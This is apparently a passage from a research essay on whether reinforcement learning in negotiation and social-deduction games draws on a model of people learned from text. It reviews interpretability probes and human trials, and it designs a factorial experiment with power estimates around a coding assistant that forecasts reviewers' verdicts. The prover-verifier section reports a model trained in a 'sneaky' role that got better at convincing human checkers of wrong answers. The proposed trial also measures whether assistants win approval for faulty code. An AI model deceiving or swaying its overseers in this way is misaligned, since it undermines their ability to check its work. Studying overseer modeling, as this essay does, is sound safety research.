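A value near 0.5 means the two networks share the feature. A value near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the trained model, and a value near 0 means it belongs almost entirely to the starting checkpoint. Lengths of 0.9 in the starting checkpoint and 1.1 in the trained model give 0.55, while lengths of 0.05 and 0.95 give 0.95.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained two base models on the same mathematics data, each once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating worked solutions. Most features had values near 0.5 in every case. Imitation produced many features with values above 0.8, whereas reinforcement learning produced very few and mainly changed how strongly shared features were active.

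Shi and colleagues then looked at general-knowledge questions that a base model got wrong but got right after reinforcement learning. They found 50 features in one model and 16 in another that were consistently more active after training. Switching these features off made the trained 4-billion-parameter model fail 46.2% of these questions on one test. Forcing them on in its base model led it to answer 36.3% correctly.

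That last number is less impressive than it looks because the base model had, by definition, failed all of these questions. Changing its answers could only raise the score, and random guessing would solve 25% of questions with four options. With the same intervention, the 7-billion-parameter model solved just 12.5%. The 4-billion-parameter base model had also scored 20.1% on a five-option test of common sense, about what guessing would give, so part of its improvement may have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

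*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. The paper's crosscoders reserve some features for each network in advance. Strengthening one of the features reserved for the trained model raised that model's rate of choosing a correct tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. The most distinctive of these features responded to the template of a tool call.

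Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoder also raised the base model's rate of naming a correct tool from zero to 6.8%, but the model never produced the required format. Shportko and colleagues infer that the shared features carry some of the ability to select a tool, while the mechanism for producing the exact format is specific to the trained model. Some of the ability could also have come from the crosscoder itself, which learned from both networks.

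Researchers therefore need to check a feature's label. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that many features that crosscoders assign to one model correspond to concepts both models share. This problem also affects features reserved for one model. If a crosscoder found a feature for "the reviewer dislikes long functions" only in the trained assistant, researchers should still use a probe to test for that information in the starting checkpoint, and strengthen the feature to see whether the forecasts change.

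### The same tests for a human model

The evidence that reinforcement learning reuses existing representations comes mainly from mathematics and tool use. Base models are trained on many worked solutions, and reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards them for producing more. Negotiation games might also reward knowledge about people already learned from text, or they might reward inferences about individuals that are rarely needed to predict text. We can only find out which by running an experiment on competitive training.

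For the coding assistant, that experiment could start with matched pairs of prompts. Simulated reviewers with known rules would supply exact labels, and real reviewers would show whether the results hold for people. Researchers would train separate probes for the reviewer's standards, the reviewer's next verdict and the assistant's own choice. They would do this in the base model, the starting checkpoint, the trained model and, as a control, the copy trained on single-player puzzles.

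Researchers would then transfer representations between the starting checkpoint and the trained model in both directions. Suppose that blending the trained model's representation of a reviewer into the starting checkpoint raises the checkpoint's accuracy in forecasting that reviewer's verdicts from 62% to 69%. Most of the gain from training would then come from a better belief about the reviewer, which the starting checkpoint could already use. If accuracy stays at 62% but the starting checkpoint's own representation works well inside the trained model, the model probably learned from the games to use a belief it already had. As a control, researchers would transfer representations of a different reviewer, which should shift the forecasts toward that reviewer's verdicts.

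Researchers would train one more copy on the negotiation games with its network frozen, so that reinforcement learning could change only a few steering vectors. If this copy also reached 71%, training would have needed to add very little. But a few vectors can also encode a habit fitted to the training opponents, so researchers should test the copy on lenient reviewers as well as strict ones.

### From decodable to inherited

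If a probe that decodes the reviewer's standards from the starting checkpoint works equally well on the trained model, that result alone does not show that the assistant inherited its gain from text.

The reviewer's comments are in the prompt, so any network that processes them will carry some information about the reviewer. Researchers can measure how much by running the same probe on a randomly initialized network of the same design. If the probe reaches an AUC of 0.75 there and 0.80 in the starting checkpoint, pretraining contributed little that the probe can detect. They should also probe the base model, since instruction tuning could have added the information.

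The trained model may not use the information the probe found. To check, researchers can remove the direction the probe found before training from the trained model's activations, then measure its forecasts again. If accuracy falls from 71% to 63%, while removing a random direction leaves it at 71%, the gain depends on information the model had before training. The gain may still also require new mechanisms, as backtracking did in Ward's experiment, in which case it would be composition rather than elicitation.

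Failing to find the information before training does not prove that training created it either. The starting checkpoint might represent it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or work it out only when reasoning in writing. Training can build new structure. For example, *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes small agents with almost no exposure to human language that learned to detect errors in their own messages. But a claim that the games created an opponent model should be supported by probes at several layers and tokens, with and without written reasoning.

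The case for inheritance is strongest when the information can be decoded from the base model, removing it from the trained model eliminates that model's gain, and a small intervention lets the starting checkpoint use it to predict almost as well as the trained model. If no intervention achieves that, the model probably learned from the games at least how to use the information.

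## Testing with people the model has never met

Measuring how well the coding assistant predicts real reviewers requires new verdicts from them, because probes can only show what information it has about a reviewer. People can serve as opponents who play against the model, judges who rate recordings of its play, or overseers whose verdicts it has to forecast.

Only the trial with overseers directly measures overseer modeling, because it checks the model's forecast of an overseer's verdict against the actual verdict. A model can beat more human opponents because it makes better moves or has become harder to predict, and a judge can admire its play even if the model cannot predict the judge's opinion.

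Such trials are rare. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) surveys 113 works, 54 of which took the system's own action into account. Of those 54, 24 used human data or ratings, and only two directly scored forecasts of a person's response made from information available beforehand. Nine studies assigned an action to the system and recorded how people responded, but all nine involved robots or tutoring programs, not language models.

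### Deal or No Deal

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) reports an early trial with people as opponents, and the best documented one. It used a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a shared pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) that are worth different amounts to each of them. After exchanging messages, each player privately submits a list of the items they will take. If the two lists add up exactly to the pool, both players score the value of their items, up to 10 points. Otherwise both score zero.

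A single number, *λ*, sets how competitive the game is. If a player's own items are worth *X* and the other player's are worth *Y*, the player's reward is

*R* = *X* + *λY*

With *λ* = 0, each player cares only about its own items. Liao and colleagues call this version semi-competitive, because the players want different things but both lose out if they fail to agree. With *λ* = 1, the game is fully cooperative, and with *λ* = −1, it is strictly competitive.

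Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against a copy of itself, kept the dialogues that scored above average and fine-tuned the model on them. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. The method is simpler than most reinforcement learning because it discards low-scoring attempts instead of making them less likely.

Sixty crowd workers then played against the model in 1,175 dialogues and were paid mainly for the points they scored. In the semi-competitive game, the model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Against a copy of itself, it rose from 0.4 to 5.8.

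### Where the extra points came from

The average score against people improved sixfold. This score is the share of games that end in a deal multiplied by the average points per deal, and almost all of the improvement came from reaching deals more often, so it is not clear evidence of better negotiation.

| Semi-competitive games with people | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.8 | 4.9 |
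| Games that ended in a deal | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Points per deal (score ÷ deal rate) | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of deals that were Pareto-optimal | 67% | 64% |

The higher deal rate accounts for 3.8 of the 4.1 extra points. If the model had kept earning 6.0 points per deal, the higher rate alone would have raised its score to 4.6.

This calculation assumes that the scores and the deal rates come from the same version of the model, which is uncertain. The deal rates are for the model after ten rounds, but Liao and colleagues do not say which round produced the 4.9, and they tested only every other round with people. In the cooperative game, the two figures come from different versions. The best score with people, 11.6, came before the tenth round, and dividing it by the tenth-round deal rate of 64.0% gives 18.1 points per deal, when even perfect play would average only about 15. The starting score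 is also uncertain, because Liao and colleagues report it as both 0.8 and 0.7. With 0.7, points per deal would have started at 5.3, and the higher deal rate would explain about four-fifths of the gain.

Two other results support the same conclusion without combining figures from different places. The correlation between the number of training rounds and the score in games with people was 0.29 across all games, but −0.04 across the games that ended in a deal. Both before and after training, about two-thirds of the model's deals with people were Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player could have scored more without the other scoring less. These shares are in the last row of the table and come entirely from the tenth-round figures.

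The model had mostly learned to finish the game. Before training, it invented items, contradicted its own offers and submitted lists that didn't match what it had just agreed to. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the self-play dialogues, and it found such inconsistencies in 27% of messages before training and 6% afterward. This best fits the last of the five explanations for the coding assistant's gain, in which a model gets better at format and rules without getting better at modeling anyone.

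The gain did not require self-play either. When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 recorded games between people, its score against people reached 4.8. Two rounds of self-play then raised it to 5.7.

Newer models have much less room for this kind of improvement. In *PieArena* (2026), students negotiated with language-model agents and reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 sessions in one scenario and 92.7% of 55 in another. If self-play made such an agent score much higher against people, most of the gain would have to come from better terms.

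### Strict competition and the inverted proposal

The strictly competitive version of Deal or No Deal is the closest to the zero-sum games in SPIRAL, and self-play failed in it. The model learned to reach deals with a copy of itself, but in preliminary tests about 95% of its games with people ended without a deal. Liao and colleagues also ran 100 games against GPT-4 after each round of training and found no improvement.

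The cause was that the model had started to submit the items the other player should receive, which works only if both players do it. Suppose the pool is three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the model gets two books and the ball while its partner gets one book and both hats. If both players submit the other's share, the lists still add up to the pool. But a person submits their own share, one book and two hats. The model submits the same list, so the total comes to two books and four hats, and both score zero.

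Liao and colleagues attribute the model's habit of inverting its proposals to a shortage of successful games. Few strictly competitive games ended in a deal, so a few odd successes could dominate the next round of training. The model may have predicted its copy's behavior very well, since the copy inverted its proposals too, but its predictions were wrong about people. A coding assistant trained by self-play could make similar mistakes about its reviewers, and testing it against another copy would not reveal them.

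### Rewarding a model for reading and influencing others

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* is more recent and uses people as judges instead of opponents. The researchers first rewarded models only for winning hidden-role games against other language models. The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the model's success rate peaked at about 88% and ended near 38%. In Avalon, where a hidden team sabotages the others' missions, the success rate rose from about 23% to 39%.

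The researchers had more success when they rewarded specific skills. To teach the model to read others, they had it state which team it thought each player belonged to and rewarded correct answers. In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. The gains were largest after the second and third missions, when players had left more evidence. A model that had learned only the answer format, or which roles are common, would not have gained more from extra evidence.

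To measure influence, the researchers had the other players vote on a proposed team before and after reading the model's message. The reward depended on the final result and on how many votes had moved in the intended direction. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B got the intended result 21 percentage points more often by the end of training. Gains were less consistent when the model had to steer votes away from a werewolf, ranging from 2 to 29 points depending on the model.

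Rewarding wins alone did work for one role, the Assassin in Avalon, who can rescue a lost game by correctly naming Merlin, a player on the other side. When the researchers kept the model in this role throughout training, its success rate improved steadily, although it said less and less during the game. Winning as the Assassin depends directly on reading another player. Winning in the other roles also depends on teammates, votes and luck, so a win is weak evidence that the model read anyone correctly.

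The reward for reading other players compared the model's beliefs with their true roles, which a real opponent would never reveal. That is closer to supervised training on answers than to learning from wins and losses, which limits what the study can show about competition. If this reward improved the coding assistant's forecasts, the improvement would be due as much to the access to true roles as to the game.

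The researchers then combined the two rewards in complete games. In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. The gains carried over to unfamiliar model opponents, as did those He and colleagues found at three model sizes. The researchers caution that this does not show the gains would carry over to people.

### Who gave the ratings?

To see whether the change was visible from outside, the researchers collected 178 ratings of complete nine-player Werewolf games, half from before training and half from after. The raters did not know which version had played. They saw every player's role and the model's private reasoning, and scored each game from 1 to 5:

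| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

On 74 matched pairs of games, the first four improvements were far larger than chance would produce. The evidence for an improvement in human-like play was weak (P = 0.067). If training had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time.

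It isn't clear that people gave most of these ratings. In one table, the researchers attribute all 178 to invited human participants. Elsewhere they mention a "scalable evaluator" for the 74 matched pairs, and they repeat the analysis without games against Qwen3.7-Plus because that opponent overlapped with the evaluator. This suggests that a language model rated the matched pairs. If so, it gave 148 of the 178 ratings, people gave at most 30, and the P value is based on the model's ratings of what looks human.

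A model's ratings are a poor substitute for people's when judging how human-like an agent is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people used a customer-service agent and rated it afterward. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and scored human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the rating scale. Its overall scores were too high by 18%.

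Even if people had given every rating, the result would show that the trained model's play looks better to an observer who can see all the cards, but not that the model could predict what the observer would say. A reviewer also cannot see an assistant's private reasoning unless the developers provide it.

### Models do not play like people

Replacing human opponents with language models would make these trials far cheaper. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows why the results might not hold for people. The study compared 411 people with four language models at rock-paper-scissors. Both groups played 300-round games against the same set of 15 programs, rather than against each other. A player can beat any of the programs by tracking the patterns in its moves.

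Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did and found the patterns sooner. The open model gpt-oss-120b did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on.

To find out how the players differed, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to improve their score. Programs scored higher for predicting a player's next move and for being simple. The best simple program for people predicted the models' moves less well than programs developed for those models, and programs developed for models did worse on people.

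The programs suggest a reason. The program for people tracks only how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models track which move the opponent tends to play after each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps a more detailed record. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, each move makes up a third of the total, so a player who only counts moves finds nothing to exploit, while one who tracks what follows each move can predict every throw.

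A model that trains against such opponents would learn to hide patterns that most people would never notice, and it might expect people to exploit patterns that they actually miss. Wang and colleagues caution that their programs describe the average person and are hypotheses that fit the data, not descriptions of what happens in a brain or a network. But the failure to predict across groups does not depend on how we interpret the programs.

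In Zhou and colleagues' study, an agent assisting customers completed 63.6% of its tasks when people played the customers and up to 77.8% when language models did. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at once and rarely lost patience. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's.

### A gain that vanished with people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured a gain with model partners and then tested whether it held with people. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had written to chatbots. The training was cooperative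 rather than competitive.

They then asked 283 new people to complete writing tasks with two unnamed assistants side by side and to choose the better reply at each turn.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator (0–100) | Win rate against the untrained assistant, with people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator fine-tuned on human text | 88.7 | 58.1% |

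The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator gained 20 points with that simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. The role-playing simulator also barely distinguished the two trained assistants, while people preferred the one trained with the more realistic partner 57.3% of the time.

A test with model partners can miss a difference that people notice, or show a large gain that people don't notice. A second simulator helped. When Suh and colleagues tested both assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5. Developers could use several simulators to choose which versions to test, but claims about people still require tests with people.

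### People as overseers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that competitive training changed how well people could check a model's work. A large model wrote solutions to grade-school math problems while a smaller model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its helpful role, the large model received the most reward for convincing the smaller model with correct solutions, and in its "sneaky" role, for convincing it with incorrect ones.

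People then checked the solutions under time pressure. As the large model's training went on, they judged its helpful solutions more accurately and its sneaky ones less accurately. The model had trained only against a small model, yet it became better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

This result still doesn't show that the model had learned anything about people, because a subtler mistake is harder for any checker to find. GPT-4, too, rated the individual steps of sneaky solutions as more correct in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues measured how the solutions affected verdicts but didn't test whether the large model could predict which ones would fool a given person. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), a follow-up that aims to avoid the method's loss of accuracy, did not include human checkers.

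Two other studies each provide part of the missing measurement. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant writes down a prediction of the user's reply before it arrives, and the researchers score these predictions at five points during reinforcement learning. The same procedure would work for the coding assistant's forecasts, but the users in that study are simulated.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) uses the real acceptance decisions on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each paper, and its scores separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.71. After the researchers converted the scores into probabilities, holding out a fifth of the papers at a time, the forecasts had a better Brier score than a forecast that gave every paper the same chance of acceptance. However, the model was judging the papers, so its success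 doesn't show that it had learned anything about the reviewers.

### A trial with new reviewers

A sound trial of the coding assistant would use reviewers whose comments and verdicts appear nowhere in its training data. The developers also should not have used these reviewers to choose prompts or checkpoints. Unlike the games, the task should have no offers, points or winner, so that habits such as expecting the first offer to fail would not help by accident.

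The code changes for review should come from other programmers, and some should contain planted faults. If each version of the assistant wrote its own changes, a version that wrote better code would receive different verdicts, and researchers could not compare the forecasts fairly. With a common set of changes, every version uses the same reviewer's earlier comments to forecast the same verdict. The researchers would record the forecasts before the reviewer sees the change and never show them to the reviewer.

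A separate part of the trial would test each version's influence on reviewers. Each version would write the explanation that accompanies a change, and the researchers would assign versions to reviewers at random. They should count approvals of faulty and sound changes separately, because a rise in approvals is a warning if the changes are faulty but may be welcome if they are sound.

In this part, reviewers should not know which version they are facing or what the researchers expect. Beliefs about the other party can change people's behavior, as they did in Devaine's experiment for the people who thought they were playing hide-and-seek. Researchers can prevent this without lying. Shapira and colleagues drew on matrix games in which participants knew they might face either a person or an artificial agent, and learned afterward which it had been. Reviewers should also meet the versions in random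 order, because people can learn with practice how to handle an erratic negotiator. Liao and colleagues let each worker play up to 40 games, which is enough practice to learn this.

### The gain with people minus the gain with models

Suppose the trial confirms that accuracy rises from 62% to 71%. To find out how much of this is specific to people, researchers would run the same test with language models as reviewers and subtract:

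human-specific gain = (accuracy with people after − before) − (accuracy with models after − before)

These figures are invented:

| Reviewers | Before the games | After the games | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 62% | 71% | 9 points |
| Equally skilled models | 64% | 70% | 6 points |

Six of the nine points would then be a general improvement, such as in finding bugs or inferring any reviewer's standards, and the other three would be specific to people. If the gain were larger with models than with people, the assistant would have adapted mainly to reviewers like its training partners.

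The human and model reviewers should be equally skilled, meaning that they catch about the same share of planted faults and reject about the same share of sound changes. Otherwise, an assistant that got better at finding bugs would seem to have learned more about whichever group catches more of them.

The groups should also be equally consistent. Suppose a reviewer departs at random from their usual verdict with probability *ε*. An assistant that predicts the usual verdict with accuracy *a* will predict the actual one with accuracy

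*ε* + *a*(1 − 2*ε*)

So every measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2*ε*. If *ε* is 0.20 for people and 0.05 for models, a ten-point improvement in predicting usual verdicts appears as six points with people and nine with models. Subtracting the gain with models from the gain with people would give −3 points, although the assistant had improved equally with both. Researchers can estimate *ε* by having reviewers judge some changes twice, far enough apart to forget the first verdict. A reviewer with an *ε* of 0.20 would disagree with themselves on 32% of the repeats.

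To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, researchers would need about 4,200 verdicts from each group, assuming the assistant's forecasts before and after the games differ in correctness on a quarter of the changes. They would need more if the gain varies somewhat between reviewers. With 30 verdicts per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05 within each reviewer, the number rises to about 10,300 per group, or roughly 340 people. Suh's and Zhou's studies were about that size, but people who can review code are harder to recruit than people who can judge a blog post.

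The subtraction probably understates what the assistant learned about people. Model reviewers share some human habits, so a better model of people would also help the assistant with those reviewers. Some of the six points that look general may come from knowledge of people.

### Why a human-specific gain has no clear origin

The trial can measure how much better the assistant predicts people, but not where the improvement came from. We would expect the three human-specific points if the games had brought out a human model that the assistant inherited from text. Such a model would describe people better than it describes other language models, so using it more would help most with people.

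The same three points could come from the games. If the opponents bargained like people, the assistant could have learned human habits by playing against them. Suh and colleagues, for example, trained two assistants from the same model with rewards from the same judges, changing only the simulated user. The simulated user fine-tuned on human text produced the gain with people. People's preferences would look the same whether the assistant learned how real users behave from that simulator or training rewarded it for using what it already knew about them.

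An equal gain with people and models would also not show whether the skill was inherited from text or learned in competition, because an inherited skill at inferring what any person or program wants would improve results with both. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know what the base model could already predict about the same reviewers, and whether the gain remains when neither the training text nor the opponents reflect human habits.

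## One experiment that combines the tests

To find out whether the coding assistant's gain came from the games or from human text, researchers could build other assistants that lack one or both, then test all the assistants on the same reviewers. This is a factorial design, an experiment that tests every combination of two or more factors.

### Four assistants

Researchers would pretrain two base models, one on ordinary text and one on text with as much material about people as possible replaced by other material. They would then instruction-tune both models on data that contains little about people, because otherwise the tuning would put back what the filtering removed. Finally, they would make two copies of each model and train one by self-play on negotiation games and the other on single-player puzzles, with the same number of tokens and updates.

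The two pretraining collections should be the same size. In chess experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the amount of pretraining data was closely associated with how fast reinforcement learning improved a model. If researchers deleted the text about people without replacing it, the games might help less just because there was less text.

Every version would forecast the same verdicts by new reviewers, before and after reinforcement learning. The analysis then takes two steps:

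benefit of competition = gain from the games − gain from the puzzles

interaction = benefit with full text − benefit with reduced text

This is a difference-in-differences calculation. The interaction measures how much the benefit of competition depends on inherited knowledge of people. If it is positive, the games help more when the model was trained on text about people. If it is zero, they help equally with or without that text. If it is negative, they help more without it, perhaps because the model learns from the games some of what it would have learned from the text.

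The two copies of a model start from the same checkpoint, so their score before training cancels out when researchers calculate the benefit. Researchers still need that score, because an assistant that scores at chance before training may not understand the task.

A large difference between models pretrained on the two collections doesn't by itself show an interaction, which is a difference in how much reinforcement learning changes their scores. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained 8-billion-parameter models with and without a large set of questions and worked answers. They then gave two of these models the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 64.7% to 64.8% for the model pretrained with the worked answers, and from 42.8% to 46.1% for the one pretrained without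 them. The models remained about 19 points apart, but the interaction, the first gain minus the second, was only about −3 points. With one pretraining run of each kind, an interaction that small could easily be chance.

### What the four scores could look like

All the percentages in this table are invented. Each cell gives accuracy before reinforcement learning, then after the games and after the puzzles.

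| Explanation | Full text: before → games / puzzles | Reduced text: before → games / puzzles | Benefit, full text | Benefit, reduced text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited human model | 62 → 71 / 64 | 54 → 56 / 56 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| New general skill at inferring opponents | 62 → 71 / 64 | 54 → 63 / 56 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Better format or general reasoning | 62 → 71 / 71 | 54 → 63 / 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
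| Part elicited, part new skill | 62 → 71 / 64 | 54 → 59 / 56 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The assistant with full text and games gains nine points in every row, so only the other three assistants can tell the explanations apart.

If the reviewers resembled the training opponents, habits fitted to those opponents would give the same scores as a new general skill. Testing more lenient reviewers would distinguish the two, because the habits could then push accuracy below 62%. If the games only connected an existing human model to the assistant's actions, none of these forecasts would improve more than they do with puzzles, and the interaction would appear instead in the approvals the assistants win.

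A negative interaction is also possible. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied how many of the harder arithmetic problems their pretraining data contained, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain, more than 22 points on problems of 15 to 20 steps, when harder problems made up 20% of the pretraining data. It added little when the data contained almost none of these problems or much more than 20%. So the sign of the interaction can depend on which two amounts of text researchers compare.

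### Same scores, different causes

A new skill at inferring opponents might help in code review only if the model already knows what reviewers care about, much as Yuan and colleagues found with number puzzles. The games would then add seven points with full text and nothing with reduced text, the same result as in the row for an elicited human model.

An internal test can separate the two explanations. If the games elicited an existing human model, a probe for this particular reviewer's standards should already succeed on the starting checkpoint. Removing that probe's direction from the trained assistant should also lower its accuracy from 71% to about 64%, the level reached with puzzle training.

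If the games taught the model to infer the reviewer's standards, the starting checkpoint should contain general knowledge about reviewers but little about this one. A probe should be able to recover this reviewer's standards only from the copy that played the games. Inserting that copy's representation of the reviewer into the starting checkpoint should improve the checkpoint's forecasts, while strengthening anything the checkpoint already had should not. These interventions are the main evidence for a new skill, because a probe's failure to find information is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

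### The predictions in one table

Qu recommends classifying each model before seeing the results of reinforcement learning. Researchers could do the same here by writing down predictions like these before any training starts:

| Explanation | Starting checkpoint, best prompt | Puzzles instead of games | Games after reduced text | Internal test | New reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited human model | Forecasts nearly as well as the trained model | Little gain | Little gain | Information from before the games drives the better forecasts | Larger gain with people than with model reviewers |
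| Inherited human model newly connected to action | Forecasts just as well, but ignores its forecasts | Few extra approvals | Few extra approvals | Old beliefs start to affect what the assistant submits | Approvals rise, forecasts stay flat |
| New general skill at inferring opponents | Forecasts clearly worse | Little gain | Gain remains if the model knows enough about code review | The reviewer's standards become readable during the games | Gain with both people and models, growing with the number of past comments |
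| Habits fitted to opponents | Forecasts worse for reviewers who resemble the opponents | Little gain, or different habits | Gain remains | A general shift toward one verdict, with no better information about the reviewer | Gain with some reviewers, loss with others |
| Better format or general reasoning | Nearly as good if the problem was format, worse if it was reasoning | Similar gain | Similar gain | Similar changes in the copy trained on puzzles | Equal gain for people, models and automated tests |

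No single column separates all five explanations. The columns on puzzles and reduced text come from the factorial experiment itself, while the other columns need extra tests on the same models.

### How many verdicts

To compare two assistants on separate sets of independent verdicts, researchers need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

verdicts for each. Here *p* is the accuracy and *d* the difference they want to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. For a difference of 5 points around 50%, *n* is about 1,570.

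An interaction combines four uncertain scores instead of two, which doubles the variance. Detecting a 5-point interaction therefore takes about 3,140 verdicts for each of the four assistants, or 12,500 in all, four times the total for the simple comparison. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) considers it more typical for an interaction to be half as large as the main effect, which requires sixteen times the total needed for the main effect. A study with 80% power for the main effect would have only 10% power for such an interaction. If its estimate of the interaction were statistically significant, that estimate would on average be more than three times too high.

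Researchers also can't infer an interaction just because the benefit of competition is significant with full text but not with reduced text. The research-methods blog Data Colada describes this mistake as very common. If competition adds a significant six points with full text and a nonsignificant four points with reduced text, the interaction is only two points and may be noise.

The calculation assumes accuracies near 50%, which requires a balanced set of code changes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 80% of proposed changes were accepted when their descriptions matched the code, but only 28% when they clearly did not. In the matching group, always predicting "accept" would score 80% and beat the trained assistant's 71%. Even with a balanced set, researchers should include a simple predictor as a baseline, because *Predicting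 Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that a change's text and basic details predict acceptance reasonably well.

Using the same verdicts for all four assistants requires much less reviewing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question, since models tend to do poorly on the same questions. If the correlation between any two assistants' correct answers is 0.5, about 1,570 shared verdicts can replace the 12,500 separate ones.

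### Why thirty verdicts from one reviewer are not thirty reviewers

If an assistant misjudges a reviewer's attitude to long functions, it will probably get several of that reviewer's verdicts wrong. Those errors reveal one misunderstanding, so they count for less than errors about different people. With *m* verdicts per reviewer and a correlation *ρ* between them, researchers need to multiply the sample by the design effect:

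1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For 30 verdicts per reviewer and *ρ* = 0.05, this is 2.45. The 1,570 shared verdicts become about 3,840, from 128 reviewers.

The effect can be much larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each of 36 programming tasks 13 times and found design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. At the upper end, 13 repeats carried little more information than one. The same problem arises when many reviewers judge the same code change, so the experiment needs many different changes as well as many reviewers.

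### Repeating the training

Collecting more verdicts makes the four assistants' scores more precise, but it doesn't measure how much those scores would change if researchers trained the assistants again. Reinforcement learning involves chance, for example in which attempts the model makes early on. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating a fine-tuning recipe while changing only the random seed. Scores varied between runs roughly twice as much as the usual error bars, which are based on sampling the test questions, would suggest.

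*What Broke & Why* applies the same power formula to training runs, replacing *p*(1 − *p*) with the variance between runs, *σ*². If scores typically vary by five points between runs, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. An interaction again needs twice as many, so detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 31 runs of each of the four assistants.

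The variation may be smaller than that. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which has AI agents train small language models, mostly found standard deviations of one to three points across three runs, with a maximum of about seven. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed by only about one point, but they all started from the same checkpoint. With a standard deviation of two points, detecting a 5-point interaction would take about five runs of each assistant.

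Researchers have to repeat the pretraining too, because one run may happen to produce a model that learns unusually well from games. Comparing two copies of that model cancels out any luck that makes both better from the start, but not luck in how much the model learns from games. Repeating only the reinforcement learning would measure this one model's response very precisely without showing whether the text was responsible.

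Three pretraining runs of each kind, a common number, would be too few for some tests. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that an exact rank test on two groups of three can't give a *P* value below 0.10, even if every run in one group beats every run in the other.

The noise from verdicts and the noise from training also add up. A study with 3,840 verdicts and five runs of each assistant would meet each requirement separately, yet it would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. Restoring 80% power means doubling both:

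| Requirement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | about 7,700, from 256 reviewers |
| Reviewing time, at 15 minutes per change | about 1,900 hours |
| Pretraining runs | 20 (ten per kind of text) |
| Reinforcement-learning runs | 40 |
| Computing time for pretraining | about 670,000 GPU-hours |

The last row assumes models as large as Akter's, each pretrained on a trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one such run takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations, or roughly 33,000 hours on an H100, a common AI processor, at 40% of its peak speed. All twenty runs would take about eight weeks on 512 H100s, the number Akter and colleagues used. Smaller models would need far less computation, but they would have to learn enough about people for the filter to matter.

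### A cheaper version

A laboratory that can't repeat pretraining could add knowledge to a released model instead of removing it. Researchers would invent a population of reviewers who, for example, distrust any change that renames a file. They would continue pretraining one copy of the model on documents in which these reviewers discuss code, and another on the same number of tokens about something else. They would then train one copy of each resulting model on the games and another on puzzles, and have all four predict the verdicts of simulated reviewers from that population.

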